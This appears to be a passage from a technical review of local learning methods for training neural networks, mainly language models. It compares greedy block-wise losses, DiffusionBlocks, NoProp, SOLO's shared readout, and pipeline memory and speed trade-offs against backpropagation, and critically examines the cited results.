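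No local method matched backpropagation's best loss of 3.62. Overlapping blocks reached 3.66, two separate blocks reached 3.73, and single-layer blocks reached 3.76. All runs used the same number of examples, so longer training might have changed the gaps.

Tests on image classifiers suggest why. The local gradients had a positive cosine similarity with the true gradient, but the similarity shrank with distance from the output. Locally trained networks were also worse at memorising random labels, which suggests they used less of their capacity. With two or three blocks, the first layer learned edge detectors much like those from backpropagation, while one-layer and overlapping blocks learned fewer.

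### The gap at 125 and 400 million parameters

In October 2026, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured the gap in much larger models. They trained Transformers of 125 and 400 million parameters on educational web text, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending a training budget well. They split each model into one, two or four blocks of equal depth. One block is ordinary end-to-end training. The loss always comes from the model's final readout, and the table shows how much higher it was than with end-to-end training:

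| Auxiliary head | 125M, 2 blocks | 125M, 4 blocks | 400M, 2 blocks | 400M, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (one feedforward layer and a readout) | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| With an added Transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Same, and the first head also predicts two tokens ahead | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

The end-to-end losses were 2.771 nats per token for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one. The best four-block result at 400 million parameters raises perplexity from 11.2 to 11.9. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one, with its larger training budget, lowered the end-to-end loss by 0.353 nats, and splitting the larger model into four blocks raises the loss by about a sixth of that amount.

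Going from two blocks to four raises the number of cuts from one to three. In most cases the gap grew roughly in proportion to the number of cuts, or slightly more slowly, so each later cut seems to widen the gap about as much as the first.

With four blocks, the gap was smaller in the larger model for all three heads, but this is weak evidence that scale reduces the gap. For the Transformer head, the gap shrank by only 0.003 nats, about as much as results vary between runs. The larger model also has 24 layers instead of 12, so each of its four blocks is twice as deep. Deeper blocks might explain the improvement, since with two blocks the gap grew slightly with model size for two of the three heads.

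### Representation myopia

Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss of each block's own head. In the 125-million-parameter model with four blocks, all four losses followed nearly the same curve. The first block, with three of the twelve layers, predicted the next token almost as well as the whole model. The larger model showed the same pattern. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block acts as its own next-token predictor and does little to prepare features for the blocks above.

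One explanation is that the first block discards information that later blocks need, just as the single unit in the XOR example keeps only $c$.

But the matching losses don't prove that any information was lost. With two units, the block in that example can also keep $a + b$ without changing its own loss, and the next block's training might fail to find the XOR. A Transformer's running total of layer outputs also lets information about earlier tokens pass through easily. The later blocks may therefore receive useful information in a form they don't learn to use.

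A more direct test would freeze the first block, train a large new network on its output, and compare the result with the same network trained on the output of an end-to-end model's lower layers. If the network trained on the isolated block's output still did worse, that would show the output was less useful, though the information might only be harder to extract. Another possible explanation is that isolation prevents the backward feature correction that Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

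The Transformer head reduced the gap by 22% to 41%, but it lowered every block's loss by a similar amount. It therefore seems to make the prediction easier to read out rather than fix the blocks' myopia.

### Predicting two tokens ahead

A local loss could instead reward a block for keeping information that the next token alone doesn't require. Moon and colleagues gave some heads a second output that predicts the token after next. If $\mathrm{CE}_1$ and $\mathrm{CE}_2$ are the cross-entropy losses for the two predictions, the head's loss is

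$$\mathcal{L}_k = (1 - w_k)\,\mathrm{CE}_1 + w_k\,\mathrm{CE}_2.$$

Using this loss at the first boundary, with $w_1 = 0.5$, helped. Using it at every boundary hurt. These are the gaps for four blocks:

| Where heads predict two tokens ahead | Weight $w_k$ by block | 125M | 400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0, 0, 0 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| First boundary | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Every boundary | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
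| Every boundary | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.085 | not run |

The cleanest comparison is between the second and last rows at 125 million parameters, because the first block has the same loss in both. Adding the extra target at the two deeper boundaries widened the gap by 0.011 nats.

Moon and colleagues suggest that this depends on how many layers remain. Early in the network, the second target helps preserve information about upcoming text, which many later layers can use. Near the output, the second target competes with the next token for the block's capacity, and few layers remain to use the extra information to improve the prediction. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to move a single two-token head from one boundary to another while keeping everything else fixed.

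These differences are small, and each configuration ran with only one random seed. Moon and colleagues estimate the variation between runs at about 0.0025 nats, but from only one pair of runs with identical settings. By that estimate, the 0.013-nat gain from the first-boundary loss at 400 million parameters is probably real, but the 0.004-nat gain at 125 million parameters could easily be noise.

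### Shortcuts in a contrastive loss

Moon and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss like the one in Greedy InfoMax, but trained the head to identify the features of a later token instead of those of a nearby patch.

At first, the wrong candidates in the contrastive task came from other positions in the same text. A Transformer's features include absolute position, so the block could recognise the right candidate, such as the features five places ahead, by encoding only each token's position and nothing about the words. The contrastive loss fell to about 0.09 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but the model's final loss stalled at about 7.25. With next-token heads, it would have been about 2.9.

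Moon and colleagues then drew the wrong candidates from the same position in other texts and added the ordinary next-token loss. Using position alone, a block could now get the contrastive loss no lower than about 2.8 nats. The loss still fell to about 0.5 because the block combined position with rough information about which document the text came from, neither of which identifies the next token. With two blocks, the gap to end-to-end training was 0.154 nats, larger than the gap with simple heads and four blocks.

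This is the same weakness as in the three-bit example with the flip rates swapped. Better wrong candidates might remove both shortcuts, but it is hard to know in advance how many other shortcuts there are.

### Memory saved and computation added

Splitting the 400-million-parameter model into four blocks cut the peak memory on each worker from 29.2 gibibytes to between 14.5 and 15.8. The reduction is well short of fourfold because every worker also runs a head that scores each of 32,000 tokens. Workers exchange half as much data because they send activations forward but no gradients back.

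With four blocks, the heads added 27% to 48% to the computation needed to train the larger model and 57% to 97% for the smaller one. In the smaller model, a Transformer head takes more computation to run than the three layers it trains. Most of the added computation comes from the separate readouts. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with copies of the final readout.

Moon and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, without accounting for this extra computation in local training. Backpropagation could have trained on more text with the same computation, so the gap at equal computation is probably larger. Local training might offset some of this disadvantage by keeping more processors busy. Laskin and colleagues measured 8% to 41% higher throughput for local training than for pipelined backpropagation with image classifiers on real hardware, but Moon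 and colleagues did not measure speed.

### DiffusionBlocks

In greedy training, every block has the same task, and the losses don't specify how to divide the work among the blocks. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) divides it in advance. It treats the network as a diffusion model, which produces an answer by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and assigns each block one range of noise levels.

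Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the target, written as a vector. For an image classifier, $y$ is an embedding of the label. For a language model, it is the embedding of the next token. Adding noise of size $\sigma$ gives

$$z = y + \sigma\epsilon,$$

where the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Let $D(x, z, \sigma)$ be the best guess at $y$ under squared error, which is the average of $y$ given $x$ and $z$. If $p_\sigma(z)$ is the density of the noisy targets for this $x$, differentiating the Gaussian inside it gives

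$$\nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z) = \frac{D(x, z, \sigma) - z}{\sigma^2}.$$

So a network that guesses the clean target also shows in which direction noisy targets become more probable. The standard equation for removing noise is $dz/d\sigma = -\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p_\sigma(z)$. One step from $\sigma$ down to a smaller $\sigma'$ is then

$$z' = z + \frac{\sigma - \sigma'}{\sigma}\,\big(D(x, z, \sigma) - z\big).$$

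Shing and colleagues print this step with the sign of the last term reversed, but the version here follows from their starting equation. For example, if $z = 5$, the guess is 1 and the noise level falls from 4 to 2, then $z$ moves to 3, halfway to the guess. The step adds a correction to the current value, as a residual block does, so a stack of residual blocks can act as a denoising process.

To train the guesses, one draws a noise level at random and minimises

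$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(\sigma)\,\big\lVert D(x,\, y + \sigma\epsilon,\, \sigma) - y \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $w(\sigma)$ weights the noise levels. Now divide the noise levels into $B$ ranges of equal probability and give each range its own block, with parameters $\theta_b$. The loss becomes an average over blocks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}_b(\theta_b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_b = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \in \text{range } b}\Big[w(\sigma)\,\big\lVert D_{\theta_b}(x,\, y + \sigma\epsilon,\, \sigma) - y \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

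If the blocks share no parameters, minimising each term separately gives the same result as minimising the sum. This is the method's main advantage over greedy losses. A block also makes its own training input by adding noise to the true target, so even its forward pass doesn't depend on the earlier blocks.

The guarantee covers only the denoising loss. When the finished network runs, each block after the first receives the previous block's output instead of a true target with added noise, so errors can build up. The argument also doesn't show that the converted network performs as well as the original trained end to end.

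With the default settings and three blocks, the noise ranges are roughly 80 to 0.51, 0.51 to 0.18, and 0.18 to 0.002. The ranges are narrow in the middle because training draws most of its noise levels there. On CIFAR-10 image generation, this split gave an FID of 38.0, compared with 43.5 for ranges of equal width on a log scale.

### How well it works

For text, Shing and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy. Their main results were:

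| Task and measure | Blocks | End to end | DiffusionBlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classification, accuracy | 3 | 60.25% | 59.30% |
| ImageNet generation, FID (lower is better) | 3 | 12.09 | 10.63 |
| Filling in masked text, bits per character (lower is better) | 3 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| One Billion Word generation, MAUVE (higher is better) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| OpenWebText generation, MAUVE (higher is better) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

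The image-generation result is a weak test of whether local losses can replace credit assignment through depth. A diffusion model already trains on one noise level at a time, so backpropagation never had to pass between denoising steps. Splitting the network does have a practical benefit, because each range of noise levels gets its own smaller network, which cuts the compute needed for generation to about a third.

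Classification and next-token generation are better tests because the original networks do need gradients through all their layers. The classifier lost only one point, but the only other local method in that comparison was Forward-Forward, at 7.85%, so it is unclear how DiffusionBlocks compares with greedy classification.

The text results are hard to compare with those of Moon and colleagues because they use MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles real text rather than how well a model predicts a given text. The end-to-end model sampled from its likely next tokens, while DiffusionBlocks always took the most likely one, which could have skewed the comparison between them in favor of either model. The text version of DiffusionBlocks also places a noisy copy of each sequence beside the clean one, which doubles the sequence length and offsets part of the memory saving.

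Using more blocks did not always worsen results. On ImageNet, the FID was best with two blocks and was worse than with end-to-end training only at six. On One Billion Word, four blocks did better than two, three or six.

### NoProp and designed representations

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) proposed a closely related idea at about the same time. Its network has ten blocks, and each learns to recover the label's embedding from the original image and a noisy version of that embedding. The loss is again a weighted squared error for each noise level, with a cross-entropy term for the final readout.

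NoProp reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.6% for backpropagation in the same architecture, and used about half as much memory. On CIFAR-100, it reached 46.1%, compared with 47.8% for backpropagation. Two versions that trained one shared network for all noise levels did worse, reaching at most 37.6% on CIFAR-100. Shing and colleagues got 46.9% when they put three separate blocks into NoProp's architecture, which suggests that specialising by noise level matters.

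Li and colleagues argue that NoProp does not learn representations. Each block passes the next a noisy label embedding, whose form the designer chose before training. They ask whether deep learning needs learned hierarchies of features.

That overstates the case somewhat, because each block contains its own convolutional network, which backpropagation trains to extract features from the image. The design fixes only what passes between blocks. Every block starts again from the raw image, so the result resembles a series of shallow classifiers that refine one another's predictions. DiffusionBlocks has the same structure. In its CIFAR-100 classifier, each block processes the image through four layers and uses no image features from earlier blocks. This makes local training easier but gives up the feature reuse across depth that end-to-end training allows. The accuracies above come from tests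 on small images with modest baselines, so they don't show how much that reuse would help on harder tasks.

### BlockTrain

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, June 2026), a paper from the company Spheroid Labs, applied the DiffusionBlocks loss to Wikipedia text, one byte at a time. With three blocks of four layers, the model reached a loss of 1.359 nats per byte, compared with about 1.32 for end-to-end training. The gap of about 0.04 nats per byte is numerically similar to the per-token gaps in Moon and colleagues' results, but it is effectively larger because a token usually covers several bytes. At four bytes per token, it would be 0.16 nats per token.

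The most useful finding is that, at low noise, a block can get a low loss by copying the sign of the noisy target $z$ and ignoring the context $x$. If the target is $+1$ or $-1$, the sign of $z$ almost always matches it when the noise has size 0.2, but only 63% of the time when the noise has size 3, so at the higher level the block has to use the context. When the finished model runs, $z$ contains no true target, and a block that only learned to copy will pass on whatever errors it receives.

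In short runs with small blocks, Toth and Oprisa found that noise levels from 0.1 to 2 gave a low training loss but a loss of 14.3 when the model started from pure noise. With levels from 1 to 10, the loss from pure noise was 2.76. Shing and colleagues used much lower noise levels by default and did not report this failure, so it may depend on the embeddings and block size.

Deeper blocks also lowered the loss. In short runs with twelve layers in total, the loss was 2.73 with twelve one-layer blocks and 2.20 with three four-layer blocks. Training therefore still needed a fair amount of backpropagation inside each block, even though each block's role was set in advance.

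Six workers on one machine, each training a single block, reached 1.385. A shorter run on three machines connected over the public internet reached 1.811. The paper's memory claim deserves more caution because the paper lists 0.198 gibibytes of optimiser memory for one block and 100.54 for the full model, but three such blocks would need only about 0.6.

### Local training after pretraining

*Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with models already pretrained with backpropagation. Its method, LoPT, places a stop-gradient halfway up the network during fine-tuning. The upper half trains on the new task, while the lower half learns to reconstruct the input embeddings from its own output. LoPT cut peak memory by 23% to 36% in supervised fine-tuning.

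They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training of the lower half | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 69.5% |
| Reconstruct the embeddings | 70.7% |
| Predict the next token | 51.5% |
| Both, with next-token prediction weighted by 0.01 | 68.6% |
| End to end | 70.2% |

The original model scored 71.5%, so LoPT's advantage over end-to-end training was mostly that it preserved slightly more of the model's existing ability. Next-token prediction was by far the worst objective for the lower half, even though the whole model was originally trained to predict the next token. The features that let the lower half predict the next token by itself evidently differ from those the upper half had learned to use.

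The conflict should be milder in pretraining, where the upper blocks learn from the start to use the lower blocks' outputs. Moon and colleagues found gaps of a few hundredths of a nat, which is consistent with this. They also point out that LoPT's remedy would not work in pretraining, because the embeddings start out random, so reconstructing them would teach the lower half nothing about language.

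## Giving every block the final output layer

In greedy pretraining, each block's head learns its own readout, and nothing makes these readouts agree with one another or with the final one. SOLO (shared-output local learning) keeps the stop-gradients between blocks but makes every head predict through a read-only copy of the final readout. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues used it to pretrain language models with up to 2 billion parameters. They describe it as the first local method to pretrain models with over a billion parameters from scratch.

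### Path, readout and residual

Suppose a network has $K$ blocks with outputs $h_1, \dots, h_K$, and the final readout $W$ turns the last output into token scores, $z = W h_K$. Let $\delta = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z$. Under cross-entropy, each entry of $\delta$ is the probability the model gave to a token, minus 1 if that token was correct. By the chain rule, backpropagation sends block $k$ the gradient

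$$g_k = M_k^{\top}\, W^{\top} \delta, \qquad M_k = \frac{\partial h_K}{\partial h_k}.$$

A local head $\phi_k$ with a private readout $W_k$ predicts the scores $W_k\,\phi_k(h_k)$. If its own error is $\delta_k$, the block receives

$$\hat g_k = J_k^{\top}\, W_k^{\top} \delta_k, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial \phi_k(h_k)}{\partial h_k}.$$

Both gradients have three factors. The residual, $\delta$ or $\delta_k$, is the error in the scores. The readout converts it from one number per token to one number per feature, and the path carries the result back to the block. Adding and subtracting the terms $J_k^{\top}W^{\top}\delta_k$ and $J_k^{\top}W^{\top}\delta$ splits the difference $\hat g_k - g_k$ exactly into three terms, one for each factor:

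| Factor that differs | Term in the difference |
|---|---|
| Readout | $J_k^{\top}(W_k - W)^{\top}\delta_k$ |
| Residual | $J_k^{\top}W^{\top}(\delta_k - \delta)$ |
| Path | $(J_k - M_k)^{\top}W^{\top}\delta$ |

Backpropagation can't compute $\delta$ or $M_k$ until the later blocks have processed the current text. But $W$ is a set of weights that already exists, so a block can use it without waiting. SOLO therefore gives every head a copy $\bar W$ from an earlier step, and the head's scores become

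$$z_k = \tau_k\, \mathrm{sg}(\bar W)\, \phi_k(h_k),$$

where $\tau_k$ is a learned number that sets their scale. The readout term is then zero if the copy is current and $\tau_k = 1$. The other two terms remain.

An example with three tokens and two features shows how much the readout can matter. Let $W$ have the rows $(1, 0)$ for "cat", $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1)$ for "car". The correct token is "cat", the final layer's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the head's are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If both paths are the identity, backpropagation sends back $(-0.16, 0.28)$. The head's residual gives $(-0.34, 0.42)$ through the same readout, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the backpropagated vector. The same residual gives $(0.42, -0.34)$ through a private readout with the two columns swapped, and the cosine falls to $-0.93$.

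Matching the readout does not guarantee a useful gradient. Yin and colleagues prove that even with the same readout and path, the gradients from the head and the final layer can point in opposing directions if their predictions are very different. In practice the paths also differ, because a two-layer head is much shallower than the blocks it stands in for.

### Weights travel back but errors do not

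The local loss trains a block and its head. Its derivative passes through the copied readout without changing it. Only the final loss updates $W$, and the last block then sends the new weights to the others. These weights give earlier blocks information about how the last block represents each token, based on all the batches so far, but not about whether the final prediction on the current text was right.

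Feedback alignment does almost the reverse, sending the final error on the current example through a matrix that starts out unrelated to the forward weights. SOLO sends each block's error back through the same matrix that the block's head used to make its prediction, so the update is the exact gradient of a local loss, and the forward weights don't first have to align with a separate feedback matrix.

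*Momentum Auxiliary Network for Supervised Local Learning* (2024), the predecessor of MAN++, is more similar to SOLO. It also passes weights back, but only from each block to the one before it. SOLO copies only the readout, but sends it directly from the last block to all the others. This makes SOLO, like MAN++, less local than decoupled greedy learning.

### Results up to 2 billion parameters

Yin and colleagues trained 24-layer Transformers on 15 billion tokens and gave each head two Transformer layers. Each cell below shows perplexity per word on WikiText, followed by average accuracy on six tasks for which the models had no specific training:

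| Training | 340M | 1.3B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 28.04 / 41.5% | 21.61 / 45.9% | 20.93 / 46.1% |
| Two blocks, shared readout | 29.05 / 41.5% | 22.29 / 45.4% | 21.57 / 45.8% |
| Two blocks, private readouts | 29.47 / 41.0% | 22.73 / 43.8% | not run |
| Four blocks, shared readout | 31.19 / 41.0% | 23.59 / 45.0% | 22.21 / 45.3% |
| Four blocks, private readouts | 31.79 / 40.5% | not run | not run |

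Perplexity is more informative than accuracy here. Two of the six tasks, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, add little to the accuracy comparison because all the models scored close to chance on them. At 340 million parameters, two-block SOLO tied with backpropagation on average accuracy, although its perplexity was a point higher.

Sharing the readout closed 16% to 39% of the perplexity gap between private readouts and backpropagation, with almost no overhead. But going from two blocks to four raises perplexity by more than sharing lowers it. During training, the four-block model with 340 million parameters had a validation perplexity 8% to 9% above backpropagation's, or about 0.08 nats. Moon and colleagues found nearly the same gap with private readouts at 400 million parameters, though their data, heads and training budget were different.

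The relative gap narrows with model size, from 3.6% to 3.1% with two blocks and from 11.2% to 6.1% with four. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had 44 tokens per parameter and the largest only 7.5, compared with the 20 that Moon and colleagues used. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the two-block perplexity gap fell from 2.8 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.3 at 2 billion, but only because backpropagation's perplexity rose from 20.0 to 22.7. SOLO did not improve between those sizes.

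The gap formed within the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed nearly flat, so longer training might not widen it.

The comparisons also leave out the heads' computation, which adds 11% to 13% per token with two blocks and 31% for the largest model with four. Eight blocks would add 89% at 340 million parameters and leave only three layers in each block, so Yin and colleagues did not try them. They also did not fine-tune the models afterwards or test long contexts or mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only part of the network.

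### What sharing contributes

To isolate the readout's effect, Yin and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model in four blocks for one pass over WikiText-103 and changed only the readout in the heads. The gradient cosine here compares the gradients that reach the blocks' outputs:

| Readout in the heads | Gradient cosine | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed, one per head | 0.32 | 98.9 |
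| Private and learned | 0.52 | 75.3 |
| Shared copy of the current final readout | 0.70 | 70.6 |
| Fixed readout from a finished SOLO model | similar to the row above | 65.4 |
| Backpropagation (no heads) | 1 | 67.1 |

Perplexity falls as alignment improves across the first three rows, but the finished readout in the fourth row gives a much lower perplexity than the live copy at about the same cosine. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the live copy took about 2,000 steps to catch up in alignment, and a cosine measured at the end of training doesn't show that delay. The finished readout had also already learned from the same text, so its lead over backpropagation doesn't come from a fair comparison. In a 30-epoch run with two blocks, the live copy had enough time to train and did slightly better than the finished readout.

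Another experiment separates the readout's content from its basis, meaning which direction in feature space represents which token. It multiplies the shared readout by a different random rotation for each block. The rotated readout contains the same information, so a head that could undo the rotation would make exactly the same predictions.

| Readout in the heads | Perplexity, no Transformer layers in the head | Perplexity, two layers | Cosine for blocks 1, 2 and 3, no layers |
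|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 76.2 | 70.1 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.84 |
| Private | 81.7 | 75.4 | 0.75, 0.64, 0.57 |
| Shared, but rotated for each block | 89.4 | 77.4 | 0.80, 0.67, 0.61 |
| One random matrix for all blocks | 104.4 | 94.6 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.28 |
| A random matrix for each block | 116.4 | 98.8 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.30 |

The rotation makes the shared readout worse than a private one, and the three-token example suggests why. If the first block outputs $(2, 0)$, the shared readout scores "cat" highest. The second block adds its update to that output, so if its head uses the shared readout, it can start from "cat" and refine the prediction. With the swapped readout, the same features favour "car". The second block then has to add $(-2, 2)$ just to restore the prediction of "cat", and the next block has to make another such correction. Consistent with this, the rotation left the first block's cosine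 unchanged and lowered the other two. One random matrix for all blocks also beat a separate one for each, so a common basis helps even when its content is meaningless. The shared readout beat the shared random matrix by a large margin, so the content matters more than the common basis.

These cosines, which compare weight gradients, are another reason not to rely on alignment. The rotated readout has a higher cosine than the private one in every block, but its perplexity is almost eight points worse. This contradicts Yin and colleagues' statement that the cosines rank the variants in the same order as perplexity does.

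Deeper heads can't replace sharing the output layer. When each block had its own output layer, even the best head depth at each of three model sizes gave worse results than SOLO with one-layer heads.

*ZeroGraph* (Ramadan, Siavoshian and colleagues, 2026) shows that blocks with no common interface can fail when assembled. They split the pretrained model GPT-2 Large into four blocks and trained each separately with a denoising loss, much as in DiffusionBlocks. The assembled model's denoising error fell by 99%, but its language-modelling loss rose from 3.6 to 10.5 nats. In other models, training each block to reproduce the original model's recorded activations, without noise, avoided this failure. SOLO is less exposed to it because each block trains on the actual outputs of the block below.

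### Why it helps in language but not in vision

Sharing the output layer across blocks gave no consistent gain for images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 split into four blocks scored 75.0% with a shared output layer and 75.2% with a separate one for each block, compared with 76.5% for backpropagation.

The number of classes probably explains much of this. A classifier with ten classes and 64 features has room to give each class its own direction, and the network can learn to use those directions even if they are random. On CIFAR-10, random and private readouts both scored 92.5%. The 40-million-parameter language model has to fit 32,768 tokens into 384 dimensions, so many tokens share directions, and it matters which ones are close together. Its perplexity was 31% higher with a random readout than with a private one. With the width fixed at 512, this gap grew from 20% for a vocabulary of 8,192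 tokens to 33% for 131,072. Since a sixteenfold larger vocabulary less than doubled the gap, other features of language, such as how unevenly tokens occur, may matter too.

The readout also determines which part of the error gets back to the network. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this in five families of language models trained by backpropagation and found that between 95% and 99% of the error's norm lay in directions that the transposed readout cancels. They argue that this cancellation makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that conclusion because the cancelled part still trains the readout. In small models, removing it from the readout's update raised the loss by 0.63 nats. SOLO's heads discard that part of their own errors, since their copies are read-only, but the final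 block's error still trains $W$ in full. Whether or not the cancellation is harmful, the choice of readout should matter more in language than in a ten-class problem, because so little of the error gets through.

### Readable features at every depth

A SOLO model can make a prediction after any block if the heads stay in place after training. Yin and colleagues compared these predictions with those from the middle layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by backpropagation, which they obtained by applying that model's final readout directly to the middle layers. On 27 prompts, the SOLO predictions matched the backpropagation model's final output token 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 16% to 51% for predictions from the backpropagation model's own middle layers.

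The comparison favours SOLO, because its exits include two trained Transformer layers, while the other model's middle layers were never trained to work with the readout. A test on the 40-million-parameter model is fairer because it bypasses the heads. Applying the final readout directly to SOLO's block outputs gave about 60% to 75% agreement with a backpropagation model read at the same depth. With private readouts, agreement was 10% to 25% until the last block. Sharing the readout therefore changes the features, by making every block represent its output in the final readout's basis. The other networks' middle layers may still contain as much information, since a newly fitted probe might recover it.

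Giving every block the final output layer also does not remove representation myopia. In the four-block model with 1.3 billion parameters, WikiText perplexity was 28.2 at the first exit, 24.8 at the second, 24.2 at the third and 23.6 at the end. The first block and its head nearly matched the complete 340-million-parameter backpropagation model. The last two blocks together lowered perplexity by only 5%.

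### Memory and speed in a pipeline

A model too large for one GPU can run as a pipeline, split into consecutive groups of layers called stages, each on a different GPU. Each training batch is divided into micro-batches so that the stages can work on different micro-batches at the same time. In the standard schedule, one-forward-one-backward (1F1B), each stage alternates between the forward pass of one micro-batch and the backward pass of an earlier one.

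With backpropagation, the first stage must keep a micro-batch's activations until the gradient has returned through all the later stages. With $p$ stages, it therefore holds activations for $p$ micro-batches at once. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the same count. Since the stage has $1/p$ of the layers, it stores as many activations as the whole unsplit model would for one micro-batch. A SOLO stage runs its backward pass straight after its forward pass, so it holds activations for only one micro-batch. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model with eight stages, peak activation memory fell from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes, and total memory on the fullest GPU fell from 19.8 to 5.1 gigabytes. Backpropagation can save as much memory by recomputing activations, but it then runs at about three quarters of its normal speed.

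Waiting for gradients also leaves GPUs idle. With $M$ micro-batches per step, a 1F1B step takes time proportional to $M + p - 1$, of which $p - 1$ is idle time known as the bubble. SOLO has no such bubble, but its heads multiply the work by some factor $\rho$. It is therefore faster when $\rho M < M + p - 1$, or

$$M < \frac{p-1}{\rho-1}.$$

Each additional stage adds another head, so $\rho - 1$ grows roughly in proportion to $p - 1$, and the limit hardly depends on the number of stages. The limit is roughly the number of layers in the model divided by the number in each head, reduced somewhat by the extra readouts. The test model had 96 layers and one-layer heads, so the calculated limit is about 70. At eight stages, SOLO ran at 1.18 times the speed of 1F1B with 24 micro-batches, the same speed with 72, and 0.94 times the speed with 256. The 24-layer architecture from the pretraining experiments,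 with two-layer heads, ran at 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of 1F1B.

### Where the 1.44-fold speed-up comes from

The highest figure comes from using the spare memory for larger micro-batches, which keep a GPU busier. With 98,304 tokens per step, 1F1B was fastest with four sequences per micro-batch, at 50,600 tokens per second, because larger micro-batches were too few to fill its pipeline. SOLO reached 72,900 tokens per second with sixteen sequences per micro-batch, which is 1.44 times as fast, and used 11.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 19.8.

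These conditions favor SOLO. The 96-layer model is unusually deep and narrow, it processed synthetic tokens, and its heads received a new copy of the readout only every 50 steps. With a new copy at every step, as in the pretraining runs, SOLO's best speed was 1.19 times that of 1F1B. Copying the readout less often is probably acceptable, since intervals of up to 50 steps changed perplexity by at most 0.4% in a smaller model. But no single run has yet combined the 1.44-fold speedup with the quality of the pretrained models.

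The batch was also small. Moon and colleagues used about 524,000 tokens per step, as did Yin and colleagues in a separate speed test. Applying the bubble formula to the measured speeds suggests that with 524,000-token batches, SOLO's lead over the best 1F1B setting would shrink to about 6%, although 1F1B would need three times the memory.

Backpropagation also has better schedules than 1F1B. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) split the backward pass into the part that earlier stages need and the weight updates, which can be done later in otherwise idle time. This raised throughput by up to 23% at similar memory without changing the training result. Yin and colleagues did not run this method, but they estimate that one version would match SOLO at 24 micro-batches and beat it at 72. In *Pipeline Parallelism with Controllable Memory*, Qi, Wan and colleagues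 (2024) also cut activation memory to half that of 1F1B with higher throughput, or to a third with comparable throughput. SOLO's sevenfold saving at eight stages is still much larger. A pipeline may be unnecessary, though, if the whole model fits on every GPU. In the tests with equal micro-batches, ordinary data-parallel backpropagation was faster than either pipeline, but it needed 40 gigabytes per GPU.

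SOLO may be most useful where the connections between stages are slow. As in other greedy training, the stages exchange half as much data as under backpropagation, and no stage has to wait for the next one to send anything back. In a two-stage test, slowing the link to one gigabit per second reduced SOLO's throughput by 1.2% and that of 1F1B by 51%. At half that speed, SOLO's throughput also fell by roughly half. Both stages ran on the same machine with an artificially slowed link, and Yin and colleagues have not yet run SOLO across several machines.

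## Comparing features and generalisation across learning rules

Isolating the effect of a learning rule on features requires training the same architecture on the same data under different rules. Even then, changing the rule usually changes the accuracy and the settings, and often introduces a new objective or auxiliary head. Any of these could also change the features. Yin and colleagues found that a shared readout changed the features at every depth of a language model but lowered perplexity by only a few per cent.

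### Layer by layer in spiking networks

A spiking network processes its input over several time steps. Each unit adds up its input in an internal state and sends a spike when that state passes a threshold. The standard training method is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which carries the error back through every layer and every time step.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Decoupled Learning for Spiking Neural Networks*, compared BPTT with four methods that omit part of this backward path. The last of them, STDL, is their own. All five trained the same networks with consistent settings:

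| Method | Gradients it omits | Auxiliary head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | None | None | 95.1% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| SLTT | Across time | None | 95.1% | 78.9% | 70.1% |
| DECOLLE | Across time and between layers | Fixed random classifier | 62.1% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| ELL | Across time and between layers | Trained linear classifier | 88.4% | 66.5% | 49.0% |
| STDL | Across time and between blocks | Modelled on some of the later layers | 95.0% | 78.9% | 69.9% |

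Omitting the gradients across time barely reduced accuracy, so the losses come from isolating the layers. Whether the classifier head learns also matters a great deal. That is the main difference between DECOLLE and ELL, which are equally local but 26 points apart on CIFAR-10.

Ma and colleagues then used CKA to compare each layer's firing rates with those of a BPTT network. As a baseline, they compared two BPTT networks with different random initialisations. STDL's features closely resembled BPTT's, while those of ELL and DECOLLE were much less similar.

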